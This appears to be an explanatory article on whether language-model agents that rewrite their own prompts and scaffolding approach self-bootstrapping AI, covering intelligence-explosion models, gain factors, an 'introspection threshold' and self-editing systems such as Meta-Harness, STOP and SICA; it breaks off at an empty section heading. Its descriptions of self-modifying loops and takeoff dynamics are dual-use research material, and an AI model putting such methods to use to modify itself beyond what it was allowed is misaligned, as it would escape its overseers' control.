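# Whether language models that improve their own prompts and scaffolding are near self-bootstrapping AI

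## What a scaffold is and what it means for a model to improve itself

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI system might improve itself, and that each improvement might make it better at producing the next one. The statistician I. J. Good described the possibility in the 1960s, but for decades nobody could build anything close to it. That changed in one respect with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a model can rewrite the scaffold it runs in. A scaffold is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a model. Most of this is ordinary text and code, which models can read and write. Researchers have built many systems that rewrite their own scaffolds, and the rewritten versions often score higher on programming tests. It is still unclear whether this puts AI near self-bootstrapping, which means recursive self-improvement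 that keeps going without new human contributions to the loop.

### The parts of a coding agent

Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites, once had a small bug that let usernames end in a line break. Its username check used a search pattern ending in `$`, which in Python matches both the end of a text and the spot just before a final line break. The fix, reproduced in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), replaces `$` with the stricter `\Z` in two places.

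Suppose a coding agent gets the bug report. The agent is built around a model, a neural network whose behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers adjusted in training. The model can't do much with the bug on its own. Hugging Face's glossary for practitioners, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), describes a bare model as having no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. It can write a request to run a program, but other software has to run the program.

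The control code, an ordinary program, assembles the first prompt from the standing instructions ("reproduce the bug before you edit anything"), a list of the available tools, the bug report and any relevant notes from earlier jobs. The model replies with a request to search the code for the username check. The control code runs the search, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. The model then writes a short script that tries "alice" followed by a line break, and running it confirms that the check accepts this input. Next, the model requests an edit and a run of Django's tests, then reports that the work is finished. The control code ends the loop and returns the changed files. The agent may also save a note on how to run Django's tests. The note goes into long-term memory, a store outside the model that later runs can search.

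Everything in this example except the model's weights is scaffold, and small differences in it matter. The faulty pattern occurs in two versions of the same check, so an agent told to "look for the same mistake elsewhere" probably has a better chance of fixing both than an agent with the same model but no such instruction.

Terminology is inconsistent. Many papers call the whole layer around the model the "harness", while Hugging Face prefers "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that runs the model. A broad sense of "scaffold" that covers both is more useful for discussing self-improvement, because a system that can edit its own source code can often edit both its instructions and its loop. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, follows the usual convention that code around the model counts as scaffolding, while code that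 changes the model's internals, such as by further training, normally does not.

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, put this into a compact notation. An agent is a pair

A = (θ, Σ)

where θ (theta) stands for the weights and Σ (sigma) for the scaffold. The scaffold divides further into Σ = (p, m, T, g): prompts, memory, tools and remaining control logic. Search results, half-finished plans and the rest of the working text belong to neither θ nor Σ. Ren and colleagues treat them as a temporary state, which the system usually discards when the task ends. A scaffold improvement then replaces Σ with a new Σ′ and leaves θ as it was, so the agent goes from (θ, Σ) to (θ, Σ′). Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, use exactly this setup, with the whole of Σ stored as one source-code repository.

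The phrase "a model that improves itself" is ambiguous, because when θ is frozen, any improvement is in the agent, not the model. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) raises the same problem about knowledge. When people say that a model knows something, they sometimes mean the weights alone and sometimes the whole workflow, and whether the claim is true can depend on which they mean. If the control code gives the model a useful hint, the hint counts as outside help when the system is defined as θ, but as the system's own work when it is defined as the pair.

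### What can change, and what lasts

A system that works on itself can change its answer, its scaffold, its weights, or the research process that produces its successor. The username bug gives an example of each.

| What changes | Example | What remains after the task |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | A test fails, and the agent revises its patch | The patch stays in Django; the agent is as it was |
| Scaffold | The agent adds "look for the same mistake elsewhere" to its own instructions | The new instruction, until a later edit removes it |
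| Weights | Developers train the model on records of its successful repairs | A changed model, whatever scaffold surrounds it |
| Research process | The agent designs and runs experiments on how to train the next model | Better methods, and through them a different model |

Revising an answer is the oldest and most common of these, and has the weakest claim to being self-improvement. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *MetaRSI / RSI2* that it "leaves nothing behind". The Django project keeps a better patch, but Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that keeping the product of a task does not improve the agent unless something reusable also changed.

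In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) order changes during deployment by how long they persist: revised answers vanish with the episode, weight updates made on the fly for a particular user or query last a session, and scaffold changes accumulate indefinitely. A bad instruction or a faulty tool therefore also stays in place, and can spread if agents share it. According to Ren and colleagues, scaffold edits are quicker to make and easier to undo than training, but more tied to a particular context. Training costs more and changes the model's behaviour across all contexts.

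Work on the research process differs from the other three because it benefits a new system. If a model helps find a better training method, its successor might get smarter, but the model itself does not.

### Who proposes a change and who accepts it

The improver is the agent or program that proposes an edit to a scaffold. The evaluator determines whether the edit is kept, and it can be a test suite, a benchmark score, another model acting as judge, or a person. The task agent is the agent whose performance the edit is meant to improve. The improver can be a separate program or the task agent itself, editing its own code.

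Liu and colleagues use "improver" more broadly, for the whole mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. They write the next version of any X as X′ = I(X; Φ), where I is the improver and Φ (phi) is the feedback it receives. It still helps to distinguish proposing changes from accepting them, because several of the systems they review can rewrite the code that proposes edits while the rule for accepting them stays fixed. Whether a change counts as an improvement also depends entirely on the evaluator's measure, which for coding agents is usually a benchmark such as SWE-bench and its variants, Polyglot or Terminal-Bench.

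SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, consists of problems that developers reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix. It succeeds if its changes pass hidden tests, which check that the problem is fixed and that nothing else broke.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these problems that OpenAI screened with software engineers in 2024. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. It had found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and signs that the training data of leading models included some of the solutions. The username bug is one of the 500, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix when given only the task's identifier.

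SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, 731 of which are public. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate of leading models on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark as a replacement for Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

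Polyglot, from the makers of the coding assistant Aider, consists of self-contained programming exercises in six languages. Researchers often use it to test whether gains on Python repairs carry over to different work. Ren and colleagues did this in their coding-agent study by moving an agent to Polyglot without further changes.

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of tasks done at the command line, the text interface through which programmers control a computer. The tasks range from configuring networks to analysing data, and each comes with an isolated software environment, a human-verified solution and a set of tests. According to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, the benchmark had 80 tasks in May 2025 and, after several overhauls, 66 in the August 2026 version. Scores on different versions are therefore not directly comparable.

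### Repeated and recursive improvement

An imaginary agent repairs 40 of 100 test bugs. In each round it writes ten edits to its own scaffold, and the evaluator keeps those that raise the score. One of the ten does, and it lets the agent repair three more bugs. After five rounds the agent repairs 55. In the sixth round it again writes ten edits, and one of them helps.

This agent has been editing itself throughout and has become much better at fixing bugs, but no better at editing itself. The edits that survived may have been a faster way to run tests or a reminder to look for a mistake in more than one place. Such edits help it fix bugs in Django but do little to help it find which part of its own scaffold is holding it back. The agent has improved repeatedly, but it could have done so just as well if a separate program that never changed had written all the edits.

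Now suppose one surviving edit changes how the agent studies the records of its failed repairs before proposing anything, and from then on two edits in ten help. The agent used to need ten edits to fix three more bugs and now needs five, so it has become better at improving itself. If the improved agent then finds an edit that raises the share of helpful edits again, the improvement is recursive.

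Sunehag defines a positive "recursive gain" as a system's contribution to a successor that needs less work to make the next improvement of comparable size, or that gets a bigger improvement from the same resources and information. Under this definition, recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along a sequence of systems. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the core of the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who in the 2000s defined recursive self-improvement as expanding a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance on tasks. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) add, in a survey called *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (the same main title as Chen and colleagues' survey), that repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement.

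Many systems fail the test at the first step. Tan and colleagues observe that the improver is almost always a fixed program, so "the loop improves the system but nothing ...". But making the improver editable is not enough. The imaginary agent was its own improver, so the improver changed in every round, but it never got better at making improvements.

Sunehag's definition depends heavily on what counts as "comparable". The bugs left after fixing 55 out of 100 are presumably harder than those left after fixing 40, so an improver that still fixes three more each round may have become more capable. For the same reason, shrinking gains don't prove that it has stalled. Scores over successive rounds therefore reveal very little about whether the improver is getting better, unless someone also tries the old and new improvers from the same starting point.

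### How loosely the literature uses "self-improving"

Published work rarely distinguishes between these kinds of self-improvement. Chen and colleagues list eight labels in use, including self-correct, self-train, self-play and self-evolve, and complain that they mix fundamentally different ambitions. A model that rereads its draft and fixes an error is described with the same adjective as an agent that rewrites its own codebase.

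Their replacement sorts papers by what the system improves. They count 393 papers on improvement during deployment, 340 on training loops that use self-generated data or rewards, 318 on improving the evaluator, 139 on automating AI research, and 60 on theory and safety. The deployment group includes papers on revising answers as well as papers on editing scaffolds, so its size is a poor measure of how much work exists on scaffold editing.

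The survey's second axis is who or what validates the improvement. A person may review each change, an automatic signal may check changes while people audit the results, or the system may generate, validate and apply changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers fall in the second group. The counts are uncertain because the survey is a sample that favours recent work, one person classified the papers, and about one in seven of the 379 papers added in a second search is only loosely on topic. The survey covers work inside AI companies only where the companies have published it.

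The survey's central distinction is between bounded self-refinement and open-ended recursive self-improvement. Bounded refinement improves a system against a fixed external evaluator and tends to converge. Nearly all the work in the 1,250 papers is of this kind. Open-ended recursion also changes the criteria or mechanism of improvement, and has no fixed external standard.

The two distinctions differ, so bounded improvement can still be recursive rather than merely repeated. An improver could get steadily better at raising scores on one unchanging test suite. That is recursive by Sunehag's criterion but seems bounded by the survey's, because the standard never changes. A system that rewrites its own standard can be open-ended without getting any better at improving itself.

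## Why self-editing might be a threshold

Scaffold editing could matter far more than the benchmark gains it has produced so far, if it is the point at which an AI system starts to improve mostly by its own work. The argument for this goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent's performance depends heavily on its scaffold.
2. Scaffolds are text and code.
3. Language models are good at writing text and code.
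4. A better agent makes better edits to its own scaffold.
5. So each gain leads to further gains.

The last two steps come from a much older argument about machines that design machines, and so do most of the objections.

### From Good to scaffolded language models

In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. His machine has little in common with an agent that rewrites its own prompts, because Good's machine already far surpasses humans when the process starts, and it designs whole new machines.

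In the 2000s, Yudkowsky wrote about "seed AI", meaning a system that gets smarter mainly by improving itself. He then argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that an intelligence explosion could start from a far less capable system than Good had assumed. Natural selection can't do computer science, yet it produced humans. An AI could therefore be a worse designer than a human computer scientist and still start an intelligence explosion, if it made many more changes and used each improvement to look for the next. Natural selection didn't use its improvements this way, since it never used the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to plan further mutations.

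Neither of them was writing about scaffolds. Yudkowsky meant an AI that rewrites the algorithms it thinks with, which in a language model are mostly in the weights.

The scaffold version of the argument developed on internet forums from 2023, when programmers were wrapping GPT-4 in loops that let it plan and use tools. Some commenters suggested that a model able to write code, propose hypotheses and run tests would be a crude scientist, and that running a great many copies might turn up better AI algorithms. They pointed to an early experiment in which repeatedly rewriting the scaffold made results worse with GPT-3.5 but better for a few rounds with GPT-4. A stronger model might continue improving for more rounds.

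In a later post, a hobbyist with no software training described spending a weekend building a loop in which a model writes a short story, criticises it and revises its own instructions. The hobbyist conceded that this was a toy, but took it as a sign that recursive self-improvement is closer than most people think. Commenters objected that the loop improves its output but not its ability to improve. One added that it would have been easy in the 1970s to write a program that makes random changes to programs, tests them and keeps the better ones, and to run it on its own code.

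That last objection seems right, because if having the loop were enough, programmers could have crossed the threshold half a century ago. Language models propose better changes, because they can read a scaffold and guess what is wrong with it. The case for a threshold therefore depends on how good those guesses are and how much they improve as the agent improves.

### Which steps the critics reject

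Some forum sceptics rejected the claim that performance depends heavily on the scaffold. They thought that elaborate scaffolds barely beat a well-written prompt, and that AI companies would rather train an ability into the model than add it with a scaffold. Others pointed to Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code, which performed worse when researchers removed parts of its scaffold. A weaker objection remains, which is that scaffold editing may have less and less to add if each new model learns in training what the last one needed a scaffold to do.

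Hardly anyone disputes that scaffolds are text and code or that models write both well. Salvaggio (2026) accepts both points in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. But he argues that much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from training on problems whose answers a program can check, and that getting better at those problems doesn't make a model better at everything self-improvement requires. He cites an experiment in which agents were given research questions from unpublished NeurIPS submissions, and the human researchers who had submitted the papers to this major machine-learning conference graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but persisted with approaches that had obviously failed.

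This evidence counts more against AI systems that run whole research programmes than against agents that edit scaffolds. A scaffold editor usually gets a test score after every attempt, so part of its work is checkable. But it still has to decide which part of the scaffold to work on and when to abandon an idea, and the agents in the experiment got those decisions wrong.

Yudkowsky raised a different difficulty for the same step, using the example of an optimizing compiler, a program that turns source code into faster machine code. Running the compiler on its own source code produces a faster compiler. Running that faster compiler on the same source code produces the same result sooner, because it is no better at finding optimizations. Yudkowsky guessed that an intelligence explosion would take much more than an improved optimizing compiler, but significantly less than a sped-up copy of the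 mathematician John von Neumann working on many problems in parallel. Coding agents are well past the compiler, but his guess still leaves a very wide range for where the threshold could be.

The conclusion that gains lead to further gains has drawn the most criticism. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Toby Ord, 2026) considers almost the same case as a scaffold editor, a fixed agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold. Ord thinks such an agent might make some improvements but is "very unlikely to take off towards infinity". The loop can run in seconds, but it covers only a tiny part of what makes AI better at AI research, so he expects it to stop producing gains quickly if nothing else changes. Salvaggio also expects loops to stall, but because the agents in a swarm are copies with the same training, so their ideas converge without varied input.

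Ord accepts that a model that edits its own scaffolding can make gains, and he could also accept that some of those gains help it find more. He questions how far this process can go.

### How large the gains have to be

Suppose that the first round of self-editing adds *d* points to an agent's score, and that each later round adds *g* times as much as the round before. The number *g* is the gain factor. After *n* rounds the total gain is

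d + dg + dg² + … + dgⁿ⁻¹ = d(1 − gⁿ)/(1 − g)

for any *g* other than 1. If *g* is below 1, gⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches d/(1 − g). If *g* is exactly 1, every round adds another *d*, and if it is above 1, every round adds more than the last. In both of those cases the total grows without limit. With *d* = 5 points, the totals are:

| Gain factor | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Eventually |
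|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 | approaches 10 |
| 0.9 | 20.5 | 32.6 | 43.9 | approaches 50 |
| 1.1 | 30.5 | 79.7 | 286.4 | no limit |

If the gain factor is 0.5 and every gain after the first comes entirely from the one before, all five steps of the argument hold, but the total gain is only twice that of the first round. So the argument also needs the premise that the gain factor stays at 1 or above. The philosopher David Chalmers stated a premise of this kind for intelligence in general, which Yudkowsky quotes as the key issue. His "proportionality thesis" is that a given increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design, which amounts to a gain factor of 1. The compiler's gain factor drops to 0 after the first round.

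Early results would be weak evidence of which row of the table a real system is in. After three rounds, a gain factor of 0.9 gives a total of 13.6 points and a factor of 1.1 gives 16.6. On a test of 100 bugs, that is a difference of three bugs, which could easily be due to luck. Ord makes the same point about models of intelligence explosions in general, noting that tiny differences decide the outcome near the borderline and that measurements of AI capability are rough.

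The model is a simplified version of one that Yudkowsky borrowed from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others, and *k* is the average number of new neutrons each one leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Yudkowsky used *k* to describe three possible futures for self-improving AI. In the "fizzle", *k* is below 1 because easy discoveries run out and each further step takes exponentially more work. In the "combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, and no single AI contributes more than a small part of the progress. In the "explosion", *k* is well above 1 and one system can pull far ahead of the others. He leaned towards the explosion, arguing that human evolution didn't need exponentially more time for each advance in intelligence.

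In a December 2008 post, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky argued that a process capable of improving other processes should either stall or explode when turned on itself, and that steady progress at a human pace is very unlikely. This is nearly a theorem in the simple model, since only a gain factor very close to 1 gives steady growth. But the model assumes that the gain factor never changes. A real system could have a gain factor of 1.3 while its scaffold has obvious faults to fix and 0.6 afterwards, or it could be stuck at 0.6 until some edit opens up a new line of improvement. Ord points out that no finite run of measurements can settle whether growth will explode unless we assume something about how the returns continue.

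The model also ignores how long each round takes. The first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled only every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. According to Yudkowsky, with the same *k* and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. For a scaffold editor, the delay is mostly the time needed to test each edit. If the gain factor is 1.1 but each round takes 20% longer than the last, the total still grows without limit, but only about as fast as the square root of the elapsed time.

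Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time". In some models of intelligence explosions, capability reaches infinity by a particular date. Ord proves that if improvement comes in separate rounds, this can happen only if the generation time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. If the generation time has a minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential, but capability can't reach infinity by any date.

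Even the gain factor depends on the choice of scale. Suppose an agent's success rate goes from 80% to 90%, then 95%, then 97.5%. The gains are 10, 5 and 2.5 points, so the gain factor is 0.5 and progress seems to be dying out. But the number of tasks per failure goes from 5 to 10, then 20, then 40. On that scale the gains are 5, 10 and 20, and the gain factor is 2. Neither scale is obviously the right one.

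A percentage score also has a ceiling. An agent that starts with 40 repairs out of 100 has only 60 points left to gain, and with a gain factor of 1.1 its total gain would exceed that by the ninth round. The gain factor has to fall before then, even if the agent's underlying ability keeps growing. The model's weights may set a lower ceiling by limiting how well it can perform with any scaffold.

### Four different thresholds

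People who call self-editing a threshold may mean that a system can edit its own scaffold, that its edits beat human ones at equal cost, that the edited system is better at making further improvements, or that the process continues without human input. People often shift between these meanings in discussion. Current systems can edit their own scaffolds, but the other three claims don't follow from that.

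Rewriting its own code is a modest achievement for a program. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's classification of self-improving systems, in which the lowest level is self-modification without improvement. The paper's example is the polymorphic computer virus, which keeps changing its own code without getting better at anything.

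A system can make better edits than humans do without improving as an editor. Suppose one in ten of an agent's edits helps, while engineers with the same budget manage one in twenty. The agent is the better editor, which would matter commercially, but its rate could stay at one in ten forever. A system can also improve and still be worse than humans. If an agent's share of helpful edits rose from one in ten to two in ten, it would have become a better improver, but nobody would rely on it if engineers managed five in ten. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* makes a related point, that for a single AI to outgrow all its rivals, self-improvement has to be the fastest route to greater capability, not just a fast one.

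A program that edits itself at random can run without human input for years, but it is much harder for a program to keep finding real improvements on its own. Once an agent passes all 100 tests in a suite, the suite can't show whether the next edit helps. If a person writes 100 harder tests each time this happens, the agent may get better at improving itself in every round and still depend on that person.

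Self-bootstrapping doesn't require beating human engineers, although a process that lags far behind them would have little practical effect. Plenty of evidence shows that agents can edit their scaffolds, but much less shows that these edits make them better at making further improvements.

### The introspection threshold

In July 2026 Zhang and colleagues proposed a different threshold, based on how much information a system has about itself. They took the idea from von Neumann, who in the late 1940s was puzzled that machines seem to make only things simpler than themselves, while living things reproduce and evolve into more complex forms. He suggested that there is a critical level of complexity below which machines can build only simpler machines, and above which they can build others at least as complex as themselves.

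Von Neumann's design for a machine above this level has a constructor, which can build any machine from a description; a copier, which duplicates descriptions without interpreting them; a controller; and a tape that describes the other three parts. To reproduce the machine, the controller has the copier duplicate the tape, has the constructor build a new machine from one copy, and attaches the other copy to the new machine so that it can reproduce too. The design also allows evolution. If the tape describes an extra component, a random change to that part of the description passes to all later generations, while a change to the description of the constructor, copier or controller usually leaves the offspring sterile.

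Zhang and colleagues replace the constructor with a simulator. Their program reads its own source code *e*, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores what happened and writes a modified successor:

e′ = M(V(f_T(e)))

Here f_T simulates the code for at most *T* steps, *V* evaluates the simulation and *M* makes the modification. The limit *T* is necessary because the simulation might otherwise never finish. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a classic result in the theory of computation, guarantees that a program can contain a full description of itself. Roughly, for any computable procedure that works on program code, there is a program that applies the procedure to its own code.

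They conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with a structure that lets it simulate itself. They call this capacity "introspection" and the level at which a system acquires it the "introspection threshold". They don't claim that performance must keep rising once a system passes this threshold, since that also depends on how the system evaluates and modifies itself.

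The main support for a threshold is a theorem about systems that can write anything anywhere in their own code while leaving the rest intact. Such a system can make an empty edit, which outputs its entire code unchanged, so it must have complete information about itself. A finite program can't contain a literal copy of itself as one of its parts, because the part would have to be as long as the whole. The system must therefore store an encoded description of its working parts and the machinery to expand it, much like von Neumann's tape and constructor. The proof assumes that the system gets none of its code from outside and computes every change itself.

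By this standard, an agent that can rewrite its scaffold but not its weights is below the threshold. Zhang and colleagues count the model as part of the agent, so such an agent can modify only part of itself. They also find that language models have patchy self-knowledge, which they call "quasi-introspection". In one study they cite, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained to predict it. Another study, of 21 models, found no sign that models have this privileged access to themselves.

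However, the theorem doesn't establish the conjecture. It concerns systems that can change every part of themselves, but an agent might keep improving for a very long time by changing only some parts. Yudkowsky notes that people got compounding returns from agriculture, science and computers without being able to improve the basic algorithms of their own brains. He takes this as a reason to expect faster growth from AI, which could improve its own basic algorithms, but the same history also shows that cumulative improvement doesn't require complete self-modification.

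The assumption that a system gets none of its code from outside is also stricter than self-bootstrapping requires. Zhang and colleagues say that a system which receives its own code from its environment isn't autonomous. But a coding agent can usually open the files that contain its scaffold through the operating system, without a person contributing ideas. It could read its code this way for a thousand rounds with no human involved.

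### Trial and error in place of self-knowledge

Perhaps a system doesn't need to understand itself if it can try out changes and keep the ones that work. Zhang and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that an external evaluator can choose between edits for the system, but can't give it the access it needs to make them. This is a serious point about weights, but it matters much less for scaffolds, because the agent can already read and write the relevant files.

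A scaffold editor can't predict what an edit will do, but an evaluator can help a great deal. The agent doesn't have to foresee the effect of a new instruction if it can run the edited version on 50 bugs and count the repairs. Even complete self-knowledge wouldn't make such trials unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues prove that no general procedure can decide, for every possible successor, whether it meets a given performance goal. Their introspective program gets around this with a kind of trial, in which it simulates itself for a limited time and scores the outcome.

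Von Neumann's account also supports trial and error. In his design, random changes to the tape, together with selection, can produce more capable machines without any way to predict which changes will be useful, as long as copying is reliable. Software achieves reliable copying with little effort, because the control code can restore the previous version if an edit breaks the scaffold.

Natural selection is the strongest evidence that trial and error can work without self-knowledge, and the best illustration of how many trials that can take. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that it went through 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms before producing humans. No AI company can test that many scaffolds. If testing an edit takes an hour, an agent finds an improvement every ten hours on average when one edit in ten helps, but needs more than a year when one in 10,000 does.

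Self-knowledge therefore seems to matter mainly because it raises the share of edits that work. That makes a sharp threshold less likely, since an agent that understands its own failures somewhat better should waste somewhat fewer trials. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the transition would be sudden or gradual.

Trial and error selects only for what the evaluator measures, a weakness that more computing power alone won't fix. Suppose an edit makes the agent better at diagnosing its own failures but doesn't help it repair more bugs in the current round. An evaluator that counts repaired bugs will reject that edit, even though it could have made every later round more productive.

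## How a model rewrites its own scaffold

Nearly all the systems that rewrite scaffolds run the same loop. An improver reads records of how the task agent failed and writes an edit to the agent's scaffold. The edited agent attempts a set of tasks, an evaluator scores the attempts, and the system keeps or discards the edit based on the scores.

### One search, round by round

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed log of one such search. The improver was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. It worked on Terminus-KIRA, a human-written scaffold that scored 64.4% on Terminal-Bench 2 at the start of the search.

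Meta-Harness saves the code, scores and full transcripts of every earlier version in ordinary folders. The improver began each round by reading these files, opening a median of 82 per round. In the first round, it found stray marker text from the control code in the model's input and guessed that this text sent the model into endless loops. It removed the markers but also rewrote the prompt to tell the agent to clean up after itself, and the score fell to 58.9%. In the second round, it fixed a different fault that made the agent repeatedly check finished work, but it kept the new prompt, and the score fell to 57.8%.

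In the third round, the improver compared the two failures, found that both used the new prompt, and attributed them to the clean-up instruction, which it said had led the agent to delete things it still needed. Restoring the old prompt while keeping the marker repair raised the score to 63.3%, still slightly below the starting score. Three more edits, to the prompt and to the way the agent waits and finishes, also made performance worse.

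The best version of the run came in the seventh round, when the improver left the existing code alone and only added to it. Before the first call to the model, the new control code runs one command that lists the contents of the working folder, the installed programming languages and package managers, and the available memory. The output goes into the first prompt, so the agent doesn't spend its first few turns finding out what is on the machine.

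The improver used one failure to explain another, which a program making random changes can't do. But its guesses were rather poor. Six edits in a row made the agent worse, although each came with a sensible explanation. The agent was tested on fewer than a hundred tasks, so some of the differences in its performance were probably luck, and the improver may have drawn false lessons from them.

The transcripts seem to matter a great deal. In a separate text-classification experiment, Lee and colleagues gave some improvers only the code and scores of earlier versions, and the median scaffold they wrote reached 34.6% accuracy. Adding model-written summaries barely changed the median (34.9%), while full transcripts raised it to 50.0%.

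The rule for keeping edits is simpler. Meta-Harness checks that each new version runs, scores it, stores it with the others, and finally picks from the highest-scoring versions. *HERO* (2026), which re-ran Meta-Harness with GPT-5 as the improver, kept the initial scaffold if no new version beat it.

Lee and colleagues compare their final scaffold with the public leaderboard rather than with the 64.4% from the search log. With Opus 4.6, the scaffold passes 76.4% of the 89 tasks, compared with Terminus-KIRA's 74.7% on the leaderboard, a difference of one or two tasks. The search used these same 89 tasks, so the winning edit may work better on them than on others.

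This loop did not change Claude Code's own scaffold. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) similarly describes Meta-Harness as an outside model searching for a scaffold that another model will use. Other systems let the improver edit itself.

### Prompts alone

The earliest versions of the loop edited only prompts. In Promptbreeder, which Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues published in 2023, a model rewrites a population of prompts, and those that score better on sample problems replace those that score worse. The model follows instructions called "mutation prompts" when it rewrites a prompt, and it rewrites these instructions too, so Promptbreeder was already changing a small part of the process that improves its prompts.

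*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) noted that prompt optimizers of the time helped a model write better prompts but not better scaffolds. In those optimizers, the program that chose, scored and replaced the prompts never changed.

In GEPA, which Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model reads the transcript of an attempt, describes what went wrong and rewrites the prompt accordingly. This makes better use of each failure than relying on a score, which shows only that the prompt did badly. The model may see from the transcript, for example, that the agent misread the question.

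Lee and colleagues argue that this approach is better suited to tasks with short transcripts than to whole scaffolds. GEPA considers one candidate at a time and reads up to about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) per step, while one evaluation in Meta-Harness can produce ten million tokens of records. In their text-classification test, the best scaffold from GEPA scored 40.2%, compared with 56.7% for Meta-Harness and 44.2% for asking the model for many independent rewrites. GEPA did poorly, but Lee and colleagues were testing it against their own system, on a kind of task that GEPA wasn't built for.

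Prompt editing is also limited by the agent's tools. A prompt can tell an agent to read only the relevant part of a long file, but if the agent's only viewing tool prints whole files, someone has to change the tool.

### An improver that works on its own code

STOP was an early attempt to let a model rewrite the program around it. An improver *I* in STOP takes a scoring function *u*, a solution *s* and a language model *L*, and returns a better solution:

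s′ = I(u, s, L)

The human-written seed improver is very simple. It asks the model for several rewrites of *s*, scores them and returns the best. Solutions are programs, and so is the improver, so it can take its own source code as *s*. It then needs a score for improvers. Zelikman and colleagues use the average score of the solutions that an improver produces on *n* practice problems:

û(I) = (1/n) Σ u(I(u, s, L))

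Each round runs the current improver on itself:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The practice problem was learning parity with noise. A hidden rule selects some positions in a string of ten bits and labels the string by whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. The program has to predict the labels of new strings from examples, some of which are mislabeled. The model isn't given this problem while it rewrites the improver, so it can't simply write a parity solver into the improver's code.

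This is the early experiment that forum commenters cited. Scores rose with GPT-4 but fell with GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral. A likely reason for the declines is that a poor improver has to write its own replacement, so the damage compounds.

Zelikman and colleagues also took a good improver from four rounds of the GPT-4 runs and tried it on five other problems. On 3-SAT, a classic logic puzzle, its solutions scored 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for the seed improver's. On a version of the quadratic assignment problem, which involves placing facilities at the best locations, scores rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

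STOP has the right structure for recursive improvement, because the program being improved also makes the next change. But the evaluator rewards improvers that write good parity solvers, and Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that such an improver isn't necessarily good at rewriting itself. They also don't call STOP full recursive self-improvement, because the model's weights never change.

### Agents that edit the code they run on

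Gödel Agent, which Xunjian Yin and colleagues published in 2024, could read and change parts of its own logic while running. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) reports that Gödel Agent could modify only small parts of itself and wasn't a general coding agent. Its tests were in mathematics and language understanding, so they didn't measure the skill it needed to edit itself.

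SICA, built by Robeyns and colleagues, is a general coding agent that fixes bugs in other people's software and also edits its own code, with no separate program to improve it. After each round, the best agent so far looks through the records of all earlier versions, chooses an improvement and writes it. Agents are ranked by a score that gives half the weight to benchmark results and a quarter each to cost and speed.

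The main run had 15 rounds, cost about $7,000 and mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the success rate rose from 17% to a peak of 53% in round 14, despite dropping from 44% to 27% between rounds 12 and 13. The best agent so far does the editing, so the weak agent from round 13 wasn't used to write the next version. The 53% is the highest of 16 noisy measurements, so it probably slightly overstates the improvement, but the final agent still scored 51%.

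SICA made little progress in a second run, which tested reasoning with competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The main agent often passed the problem to a reasoning model, o3-mini, which was already good at such problems. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added reasoning steps interfered with o3-mini's own reasoning.

### Keeping an archive of variants

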